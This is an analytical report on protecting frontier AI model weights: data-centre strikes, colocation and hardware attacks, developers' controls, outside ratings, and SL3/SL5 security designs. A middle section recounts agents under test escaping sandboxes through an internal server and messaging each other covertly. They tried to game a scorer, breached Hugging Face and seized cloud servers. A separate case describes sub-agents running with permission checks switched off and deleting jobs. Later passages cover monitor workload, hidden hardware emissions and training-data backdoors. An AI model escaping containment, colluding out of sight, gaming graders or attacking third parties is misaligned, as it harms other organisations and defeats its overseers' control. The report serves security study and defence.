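On 1 March 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone shot down over Bahrain damaged a third. These incidents caused outages in the region, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. About a month later, Iran threatened a $30 billion data centre in the UAE that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, but did not carry out the threat.

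Neither Amazon nor its customers are publicly known to have trained large models at the three damaged sites. For comparison, Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. There is no public record of a military attack on a site known to train frontier models. But the Gulf strikes show that a government is willing to attack commercial data centres and can reach them with inexpensive drones.

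A bomb could put a cluster out of action without exposing its secrets. If a recent checkpoint exists elsewhere, the developer can in principle resume the run on other machines, although finding them would be hard. Help Net Security notes that racks drawing more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older data centres can't provide without rebuilding. Keeping a distant copy also conflicts with a strict limit on how much data can leave the cluster. One compromise is to carry an encrypted copy to another site every few days and accept that a strike could lose the training done since the last copy.

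Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, whose work Help Net Security summarises, point out that an attacker can also disable a site through its cooling or power controls, which leaves less evidence of who did it. Their model is qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely or how costly such an attack would be, although the consultancy Gladstone AI has published estimates for sabotage.

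Thieves have also attacked lorries carrying AI servers. In two recent cases in California, they rammed the escorting security vehicles and took equipment worth millions of dollars, according to *AI-servrar är det nya guldet* ("AI servers are the new gold"), an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS that relays a report by *Wired*. New servers on their way to a data centre presumably contain no models, so the owner loses hardware and time. Secretly tampering with servers before delivery would be more dangerous to the weights, but neither case involved this.

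Shared buildings are a more speculative risk. An article excerpted on the discussion site Drudge Retort warns that American companies may be training models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. It says that this kind of sharing, called colocation, accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term contractors often replace parts at these sites, and one of them could install a listening device or an altered component.

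The article doesn't describe a case of this happening to an AI developer, but the danger is credible because the TEE.fail attack required less than $1,000 of equipment, given physical access to a server. A training run on tens of thousands of GPUs normally fills whole halls or buildings, so the problem is more serious for smaller developers and for copies of a large model that a company stores or runs in rented space.

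### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Developers now train models to work as agents, which use tools such as a command line and carry out many steps without human help. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts, thousands of agents work on practice tasks at once. Their programs run in sandboxes, computers that are supposed to be isolated from everything else. A developer's cluster therefore runs a lot of code that no person has reviewed.

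OpenAI used the same system of sandboxes for training and testing. In July 2026, it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model there on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could fetch software from an internal server. OpenAI explained in a technical report the following month that agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet.

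They also used the server to leave each other messages. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

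#### Why they did it

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI says they were searching for the solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the agents had already worked out answers that would have passed.

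The attack was a by-product of a test, and nobody had told the agents to break into another company. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

#### What they reached

The agents used passwords that other people had accidentally published, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers. They gained full control of at least one server, collected credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours.

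Hugging Face supplies models and datasets to much of the AI industry, so an intruder who changed them could affect training runs elsewhere. The agents edited a private code repository and proposed a change, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On the internal software server, they replaced a trusted container image with their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that another job had used the replacement. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's cloud servers and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys. They then created connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. In describing this activity, OpenAI mentions credentials and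 control of computers, but not model weights. The company says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products.

The evidence is stronger for the attack on Hugging Face than for what happened inside OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records before it knew who was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and the stolen credentials matched those that OpenAI later found. The three outside investigators read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI to analyse them. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit. For that compromise, the public must rely on OpenAI's own account, including its statement that advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

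#### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for others on the software server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
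| 5 July | Responders find that agents have administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |

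On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. They repaired the server as they would after an ordinary break-in and let the same kind of test continue.

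Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one practice task, an agent got into the location where the hidden reference program was stored, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as the run went on. Better sandboxes can contain such a model, but they do not remove this tendency.

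An egress limit would hardly have slowed the attack, because the agents mostly sent short commands. The largest file in OpenAI's account, at 731 megabytes, was an inbound transfer. Blocking all outbound connections except to a few approved destinations would have been more useful, as long as none of those destinations could relay messages to the rest of the internet.

#### What changed

OpenAI removed the software server from its sandbox system and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage and deleted the available copies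 from their original locations, which also left fewer places from which someone could steal them.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That test favours the new monitoring, because OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying the incident. Hugging Face fixed both flaws that had let the agents run code, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials.

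### Other incidents with agents

Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems, but without having to break out first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which an outside tester's system was connected to the internet by mistake, although the testers had told the models it was not. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, and ten of 122 runs led to unauthorized actions against real targets. None of these incidents began in Anthropic's training clusters.

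Another incident did take place on an Anthropic cluster, which the company describes as holding very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and old instructions caused it to start several other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many jobs. According to the blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone.

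Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because neither its logs nor its monitoring covered the employee's use of AI. It's unclear from the commentary whether the deleted jobs were training runs. If they were, the teams could have restarted them from their last checkpoints, losing hours of progress rather than weeks. An agent with similar permissions over storage could have deleted the checkpoints as well.

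Since then, Anthropic has added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, and has hardened its clusters in other ways, such as blocking outbound traffic by default. At the time of its August report, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee and every use on sensitive clusters.

OpenAI had a further incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent got past a filter on internet addresses during training and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and soon afterwards paused other work with its most capable models. The article reports no theft of weights or damage to the cluster. It is still a bad sign that an agent got past the network controls two months after OpenAI had begun to tighten them.

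### Where the intruder starts

The table compares the main incidents by whether the target was known to train AI models.

| Incident | Known to train models? | Confirmed loss or damage |
|---|---|---|
| European supercomputers, 2020 | No large AI models publicly known | Credentials, weeks or days of service, some computing power |
| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Some machines held models; no frontier developer named | Computing power and passwords |
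| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | A discussion forum, not a cluster | Details of technology |
| Amazon sites in the Gulf, 2026 | Not publicly known | Buildings and service |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hosts models and datasets for others | Credentials, private code and data |
| OpenAI's sandboxes, July 2026 | Yes, used in training and tests | Control of servers, credentials |
| Anthropic's cluster, 2026 | Not stated | Deleted jobs |
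| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | Yes | Contact with an outside service |

The outsiders needed a login, an exposed service or a weapon, but AI agents start work with an account and permission to run code, so defences at the edge of the network cannot keep them out. In this respect they resemble insiders more than hackers, but unlike human insiders, thousands of them may run at once, and what one discovers can reach the others within minutes.

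Agents also don't fit well into RAND's attacker classes. An ExploitGym run has no hostile staff and no budget for an attack, but OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in one product in a few weeks. RAND's experts had thought it unlikely that a lone professional would find and use even one such flaw.

Stealing weights would still be harder. A sandbox normally contains only the agent's tools, while the weights stay on the accelerators that compute its answers. An agent would have to reach those machines or the checkpoint store and then move terabytes through the network, where an egress limit would be effective. Encrypting the checkpoints might not be enough, because the agents at OpenAI obtained tokens for the service that stores the company's keys.

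## What developers report and what outsiders found

Most of what the public knows about the protection of current AI models comes from the companies that own them. Anthropic publishes the most detail, and it says its protections aren't meant to stop advanced state attackers or employees with access to the systems that hold the weights. Outsiders have rarely been able to inspect any company's controls. The few public judgements by outsiders put the leading developers at or slightly below RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

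### OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, OpenAI published two posts about its security, which are now mainly of historical interest. The first, in May, listed what it wanted the industry to build, such as accelerators that receive encrypted weights and decrypt them only on an authorised chip. The second, in June, described the research clusters OpenAI ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held sensitive weights, and machines could connect outside the cluster only to approved addresses.

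A list of approved destinations won't keep agents contained if one of those destinations is insecure. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal software server on such a list.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security against corporate espionage. The company had begun to check fingerprints at some doors, keep some of its technology on offline computers, block outgoing connections by default, and limit which employees could discuss a new model. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was hiring from the CIA in November 2026 to counter foreign spies.

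In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. "Critical" is the highest level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It requires safeguards during development, so research on a model at that level can't proceed without adequate security.

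Such a pause is more convincing than a written promise because the company loses time. Outsiders could see that the release was slower, but not which projects stopped or whether every project that resumed had met the requirements.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In 2023, Anthropic called for protecting frontier models far better than other commercial technology, and said it was still putting its own recommendations into practice. In May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, since it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require the standard. The company described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization and the first limits on outgoing bandwidth.

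About a week earlier, the company had changed its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The timing drew criticism because the change made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains a further change to the policy. Earlier versions combined general goals with lists of required controls. The company dropped the lists, which it found "overly rigid", but kept the tiers. An auditor could check the lists item by item, but must use judgement to decide what counts as "highly protected against most attackers". However, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more facts than the old policy did.

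The February report names ten "notable" controls on model weights, and the August report lists the same ten.

### How the controls work on one request

Suppose a researcher wants to open a checkpoint. Anthropic doesn't describe the process step by step, but its controls would plausibly apply in this order:

1. **Device check.** The researcher has to use a computer that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved. A thief who types a stolen password into another machine gets no further.
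2. **Approved software.** The computer runs only programs on an approved list, which can block malware however it arrived.
3. **Hardware key.** The researcher proves their identity with a small physical device that works only with the genuine login site. A fake login page therefore collects nothing useful.
4. **Second approver.** Another employee has to approve the request.
5. **Session and location.** Powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. The system also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, so a thief can't use a copied login token from their own computer.
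6. **Limits on copying.** Cloud rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, and barriers between networks make it harder to reach the weights from a less sensitive system.
7. **Logging.** A central system collects records of activity and looks for unusual patterns.
8. **Egress limit.** If everything else fails, the cap on outgoing data slows the theft and makes it easier to notice.

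Different attackers meet different parts of this sequence.

| Attacker | Main obstacles | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a stolen password | Device check, hardware key | The criminal tricks staff into approving a new device |
| Malware on an approved computer | Approved software, second approver | An approved program has a flaw, and the malware acts during a genuine session |
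| Researcher with approved access | Limits on copying, logging, egress limit | The researcher has already passed the first five checks |
| Administrator of the login system | Logging and egress limit, if other people control them | The administrator can approve devices, lengthen sessions and change network rules |
| Technician at a cloud provider | The provider's own security, encrypted memory where it is in use | Physical access bypasses the login checks |

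The fourth row matters because the ten controls are not all independent of each other. At least four of them (device approval, session length, network rules and storage limits) probably depend on settings in the same few cloud systems. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 and four at SL4, but the published list doesn't show how many Anthropic has.

The second approver is only useful if they read the request carefully. Anthropic describes a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming agent, which often asks an employee to approve a command before running it. Nearly every command is harmless, so people stop paying attention, and their reviews seem weak against even simply disguised harmful commands. A colleague who approves dozens of legitimate requests for weights could become careless in the same way, although these requests should be rarer, which would help.

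Logging has a related weakness, since somebody has to act on the alerts. In February, an AI system monitoring Anthropic's internal coding agents flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second AI system filtered out false alarms, and a researcher looked at summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. By August, the number of cases for human review had risen to about 50 a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The monitoring covered a quarter of the agents' most consequential actions, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic.

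Anthropic published a test of the February system, which caught 91% of 187 staged attacks, but gives no comparable results for the ten controls on weights. The only figure in the February list that outsiders could use in a calculation is the one-hour session length. Anthropic doesn't publish its egress cap, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or years.

### Whom the protections are not meant to stop

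Anthropic says that ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers outside governments, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It puts three groups out of scope:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new combinations of attacks or by compromising an employee
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state and the ability to use zero-days
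- sophisticated insiders

The third group, sophisticated insiders, consists of everyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access to them. Despite the name, they need no special skill. The researcher in the example above would qualify just by being allowed to submit the request.

The second-approver rule therefore mainly restrains people whom Anthropic does not claim to stop, though it also stops an outsider who has taken over one account. Anthropic does not promise protection against a criminal group that bribes the right employee.

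In its August report, Anthropic repeats these exclusions and adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop advanced state attackers and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic can assess its own security and has little to gain by inventing a weakness, but its claim about competitors is less reliable because it presumably can't inspect their systems.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from several providers, some of which have less mature security than others. Its models are improving faster than its defences. And as the company makes it harder to distil its models or use them anonymously, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

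### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic doesn't own all the machines that hold its weights. According to the February report, customers can use Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Some of the cloud providers' staff can therefore access the hardware.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic's safety policy, argued that keeping model weights on Google's and Microsoft's servers probably put Anthropic in breach of that policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage. Both companies develop competing models and have highly skilled engineers with access to their own data centres. Habryka argued that Anthropic could hardly stop either company from taking the weights if it decided to.

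Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to every environment where it deployed its models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. His reply addresses the accusation that Anthropic had quietly exempted its partners, but doesn't explain what would stop a cloud administrator.

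Part of the argument was about whether a Microsoft technician counts as an insider under the policy. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders, but listed "internal employees" as a separate group of potential attackers. A Microsoft technician is not an Anthropic employee, so on a literal reading the technician is an outsider whom the standard has to stop. However, the definition refers to people with access to "systems that process model weights", which describes the technician quite well. Some readers thought it meant people with permission to use the weights, while others pointed out that access to a machine is different from such permission. One participant offered to bet on how a neutral reader would decide, but was only 75% confident of winning.

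Anthropic doesn't claim to stop cloud staff if they count as insiders; if they count as outsiders, it does claim to, but it hasn't published the evidence. The best technical safeguard would be confidential computing, though the TEE.fail experiment defeated current versions of it with cheap equipment and physical access.

A cloud company seems unlikely to steal from a customer deliberately, because discovery would ruin its reputation with every other customer. A dishonest technician, or a spy who took a job there, is a more realistic danger. Outsiders can't determine the risk without seeing the contracts and the technical set-up, both of which are confidential.

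### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced security improvements after its models had entered other organisations' systems. Most of the work on its own infrastructure had started earlier. In April, the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The resulting effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

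Anthropic blocked all outgoing traffic from its clusters by default and reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights. It also made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, retired old configurations, and improved its monitoring of activity on each machine. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet fixed criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

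The default block restricts where data can go. If an intruder finds a permitted destination, the bandwidth cap still forces them to move terabytes slowly. Fewer permanent accounts would help against both thieves and misbehaving agents.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a six-week delay in training the company's next model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. He called it a proactive decision and said no security incident had caused it. Anthropic had set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

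The 18,000 fixes are hard to interpret because a missing update on a test machine counts the same as a flaw that exposed a checkpoint. The total could equally reflect thorough work or poor initial security. The restricted environments are more promising because they are consistent with RAND's advice to keep weights in a few closely guarded places, but the article doesn't say who can enter them or whether training takes place inside.

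Replacing outside software addresses a weakness that testers had recently demonstrated. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that in October, authorized security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its staff use, by exploiting flaws in other companies' products. He adds that OpenAI also does much of its work on Slack. An intruder in a company's Slack might not find any weights but could read about training methods, as someone did on OpenAI's internal forum in 2023, and the ten controls on weights would do little to prevent that.

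### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published commitments rather than descriptions of their clusters. These commitments are the 2025 versions, and companies often revise such documents.

| Developer and document | Commitment on the theft of weights | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommends protection roughly equal to RAND's SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it | The levels have public definitions, but an assessor would need access to Google's systems |
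| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | For a model with critical risks, limits access to a few experts and prevents theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Hardly at all, since Meta decides what is practicable |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | States that its security is already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information | The claim is clear, but xAI gives little evidence for it |

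Google's document is the most useful for comparison because it ties each capability to a level on an outside scale. Google presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, since one company's security achieves little if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere. That reasoning is sound, but any company could also use it as an excuse to wait for the others.

xAI's statement is the boldest. In the same month, the company sued the former engineer it accused of copying files about Grok. An engineer moving to a competitor is a motivated non-state attacker. If the accusation is true, either the files were not "critical" or the claim was wrong when xAI published it.

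### Who reviews the developers' accounts

Anthropic withholds some details from its public reports. In the February list of controls, the only marked redaction concerns two-party approval. In August, the company removed caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which ones. This is defensible, because publishing a control's exact weaknesses would help attackers, but it also means the public list describes the controls at their best.

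For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised some external reviewers the same access and made the redacted text available to technical employees. This makes it harder for the company to hide an embarrassing fact by claiming it must stay secret. But reading a description of an egress limit doesn't test whether data can get past it.

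A METR staff member also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. No comparable outside test of the controls on model weights is public. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Auditors who check companies against these standards mostly examine whether a company has sensible controls and follows them, which doesn't establish that a skilled team of attackers would fail.

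The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should next time.

Outside review is valuable even when a company is trying to be honest, as a recent mistake at Anthropic shows. After its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It later disclosed a fourth, from January (Anthropic, 2026). The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for METR. The prospect of outside review led to a more complete search before METR had reported anything.

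Amodei conceded the general point in September, writing of the company's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He has since proposed a legal requirement for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators could check many of the claims above if some were security specialists. They would also add to the number of people with access to sensitive systems, so they would need the same supervision as everyone else.

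### Gladstone AI's site visits

Gladstone AI, a US consultancy that advises the government on AI risks, published the best-known outside account of physical security in April 2025. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, visited data centres with former special forces personnel and interviewed national security officials, data centre operators and people from AI companies. They concluded that current AI data centres were vulnerable to theft and sabotage, and that the new sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme would probably have the same weaknesses.

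They estimate that an attack costing roughly $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. The low cost and long outage imply that the attack would hit a part that is both exposed and slow to replace.

Gladstone responsibly removed the details of the attack from the public version, but readers therefore cannot check which component is vulnerable, whether operators keep spares, or whether the method would work at other sites. The estimate also comes from people imagining an attack rather than carrying one out. It is credible evidence that experienced saboteurs saw a serious weakness, but much weaker evidence for the exact cost or length of the outage.

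The report also gives secondhand accounts of two attacks. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a major American technology company's AI data centre. In the other, they targeted a component whose failure would have taken a site offline for months. Gladstone names neither the companies nor the attackers, and it doesn't say that the stolen property included model weights, so the first case isn't a confirmed theft of a frontier model.

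A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that staff had used the company's internal chat to report a serious vulnerability, which remained open for months. OpenAI told *Time* magazine that the claims seemed outdated and didn't reflect its current practices. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders can't establish whether OpenAI fixed the flaw without the redacted details. Gladstone also argues for a much larger government role in AI security, and alarming findings help its case.

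### The Financial Times report of December 2026

The most recent outside judgement covers OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Some retellings are harsher. For example, a summary of Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below level 3 rather than at or just below it.

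*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports comments from two named former White House officials. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered far too little against China. Anne Neuberger said the companies' spending on security doesn't match the dangers they describe, and that they should have to do more.

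In response, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic agreed that defending against states needed more investment and called for cooperation with the government. Faisal, writing for a small technology site, reports that Anthropic also objected to how the newspaper described the assessments, because RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

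That objection doesn't necessarily mean the rating is too low. An assessor without access may miss undisclosed defences, but may also miss weaknesses such as a forgotten checkpoint on a badly protected server. Accounts of the report also don't specify whether the rating covers training clusters, the servers that answer customers, or both, or when the assessments were made. They may predate Anthropic's changes in the autumn.

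The rating for Anthropic agrees with what the company has published. SL3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, whereas Anthropic claims to stop most criminals but only those insiders without access to the weights. Taken literally, that is slightly less than SL3, so a reader could have reached much the same conclusion from the company's public reports.

OpenAI has not published as clear an account of whom its protections should stop, so its rating depends more on the two unnamed people. A data centre security specialist gave a similar estimate in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The specialist thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching a solid SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no company states its level publicly. The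 two judgements may not be independent, because specialists in this small field often know one another.

It is uncertain whether companies are at SL3 or just below it, but the difference mostly affects how well they can stop criminals and insiders. Even a company that fully met SL3 would not be expected to stop a standard operation by a leading cyber power.

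## Standards, laws and designs for stronger protection

In 2026, RAND and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, published three designs for protecting AI models. One is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and the other two are meant to stop the most capable states. Legal requirements are less strict. The EU requires adequate protection for the most capable models, while California and New York mainly require developers to describe how they protect theirs.

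| | SL3 framework | Draft SL5 standard | Secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations by leading states | The most advanced states |
| What it protects | Model weights | Weights, research and data during training and internal use | Trained models that answer queries |
| Main method | 262 security controls | Air gap, weight enclaves and a physical cap on outgoing data | Strict partitions, one-way links and mathematical proofs |
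| Preparation | Six to 12 months | Several years, then up to six months to switch on | Buildable now, according to RAND |

### 262 controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns a general level of protection into 262 specific controls, which developers can introduce in stages. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. They come from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which is also the basis for the agency's rules for supercomputers.

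Many controls in the NIST catalogue contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain actions, but lets the organisation choose the actions. The draft SL5 standard, an AI framework that uses the same catalogue, fills in this blank with operations on model weights. It also requires one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian.

NIST prescribes 287 controls for ordinary government systems of moderate sensitivity, so the SL3 list is not unusually long. But the number of controls is a poor guide to the effort involved, because a single control limiting permissions to the minimum necessary could force a developer to reorganise how hundreds of researchers work. The estimate of six to 12 months is RAND's own, and the framework is too recent for any developer to have tested it over a full year.

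Auditors can check these controls one by one, which they can't do with the general goals Anthropic now uses. A public list that RAND can revise might avoid some of the rigidity that led Anthropic to drop its own lists, and would let outsiders compare companies.

Two other publications examine where existing standards fall short. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft released for comment in July, starts from supercomputing practice and makes basic recommendations for AI data centres.

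### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and changes to chips. A company that followed the whole draft would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards to reach SL5.

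The draft considers a developer that is close to automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so cutting the model off from the internet would cost less than it would today. Security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but according to its acknowledgements, contributing doesn't mean endorsing it.

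#### Two networks, one inside the other

The outer SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or any other external network. It can include offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are inside this network. An enclave contains the most valuable models and every system that has to read their weights, whether to train them, run them or study their internals. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

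#### Rooms, people and supplies

The rooms follow American government standards for handling secret intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. Racks that process protected models need extra shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is there partly because an advanced model might send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

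Staff belong to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Such a rule would have covered Linwei Ding's talks with a Chinese start-up, but it relies on honest reporting, and Ding gave Google a false statement when it questioned him.

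Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the developer tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Security requirements also apply to suppliers' subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where feasible, though this is difficult for accelerators because few companies make them.

Training data is also part of the supply chain, so all data from outside goes first to a physically separate staging area, where software looks for poisoned documents and people review what it flags. These checks can't be relied on to stop a determined attacker, and according to the draft, today's detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated opponents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in laboratory models, so an attacker who planted 25,000 could succeed even if the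 filter caught 99% of them.

### Secure inference data centres

RAND's design for a secure inference data centre protects models that have finished training. It uses data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. For example, an optical cable may have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so software cannot reverse the flow of data. Questions could enter through one such link and answers could leave through another.

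The answers still have to come out, so an intruder inside could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. The one-way links must be combined with strict partitions and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component follows its specification. Each component has only the features it needs, partly because a small component is much easier to verify than a general-purpose operating system. A proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification or physical attacks that the specification doesn't address.

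In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It now says developers can build SL5 data centres with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible if the new claim applies only to data centres with a much narrower purpose. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its limited connectivity and other restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses.

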